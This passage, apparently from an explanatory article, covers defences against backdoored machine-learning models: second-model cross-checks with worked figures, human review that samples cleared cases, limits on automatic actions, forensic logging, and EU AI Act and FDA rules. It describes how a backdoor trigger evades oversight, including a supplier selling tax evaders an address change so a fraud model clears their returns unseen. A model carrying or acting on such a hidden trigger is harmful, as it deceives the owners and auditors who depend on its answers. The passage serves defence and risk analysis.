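An owner who can't meet these conditions can still limit the harm from wrong answers, for example by running a second model and sending a case to a person whenever the two disagree. Suppose a system receives 10,000 clean inputs and 100 triggered ones, and the first model has a backdoor that works on 95% of triggered inputs. Each model is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, and an independent second model would give the attacker's answer on 1% of triggered ones.

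| Result | Second model of separate origin | Copy from the same altered source |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs that fool the first model | 95 | 95 |
| False answers that both models give | 1 | 95 |
| False answers that reach a person | 94 | 0 |
| Clean inputs that reach a person | About 950 | 0 |

The independent model stops nearly all the attacks but adds about 950 reviews, while the copy stops none. Using more copies doesn't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a network in which three copies of another network vote on the answer, and it computes exactly the same function as one copy.

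A shared origin can be hard to spot. If two suppliers each fine-tune the same tampered backbone, their models will disagree on some clean inputs and so look independent, but may still agree on the trigger. Let q be the chance that the second model shares the backdoor. The expected number of false answers that pass is then

95 × (q + (1 − q) × 0.01)

If q is 10%, about ten get through instead of one, so the owner gains more from checking where the second model came from than from making it slightly more accurate.

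The 1% figure may also be too optimistic. In HiddenLayer's test, the untampered model gave the attacker's answer 36.2% of the time. A second model that was equally inaccurate would let about 34 of the 95 attacks through.

### Limits outside the model

A plausibility check compares the model's answer with information from another source. A car can check a sign reading against its map, and a shop can check a banknote's reported value against its size. These checks catch absurd answers, but an attacker who knows the rules can choose a false answer that passes.

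Human review has to include cases the model has cleared. In an example from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a tax office has staff examine only the returns its model flags as possible fraud. The model's supplier can then sell tax evaders a small change to how they write their address, so that the model clears their returns and no auditor sees them.

The office could instead review every return that claims a refund above a set limit, however the model classifies it, and a random 1% of the others. An attacker would have to stay below the limit, and if they filed 50 false returns, there would be about a 39% chance that an auditor would see at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise the fraud.

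Limiting what a model can do automatically reduces the loss from each error. If a lender automatically approves loans of up to $5,000, 50 approvals caused by the trigger cost at most $250,000, compared with $1 million if the limit is $20,000. The limit has to be in separate code that the model's supplier can't change. A car often can't wait for a person to decide, so it needs a second sensor or a safe default such as gentle braking.

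Records can help to prevent further errors after one has occurred. A useful record includes the exact input, the answer, the hash of the model file and the versions of the compiler and hardware. An investigator can run the same input through a freshly loaded copy of the model. A different answer would point to a change in memory, the compiled program or the chip, although ordinary rounding can also cause small differences.

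Stored inputs also provide the triggered examples that Kaneko's defender needs. With the signature backdoor, an investigator who finds the public key in the model can find every past use by checking every stored input for a valid signature. But keeping scans and face images creates a privacy risk, so the owner has to decide how long to store them.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors. These requirements cover many of the attacks described here, but they don't prescribe a backdoor test or set a detection rate.

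Other articles require some of the limits above. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires human oversight. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set these dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list of high-risk uses leaves out systems that detect financial fraud and those that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as face logins.

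The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats tampering as part of a medical device's cybersecurity. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider and asks them to explain how they control such risks. The draft is not binding and doesn't prescribe a backdoor test either. Under both sets of rules, whether anyone looks for a backdoor therefore depends largely on the manufacturer's own risk analysis.
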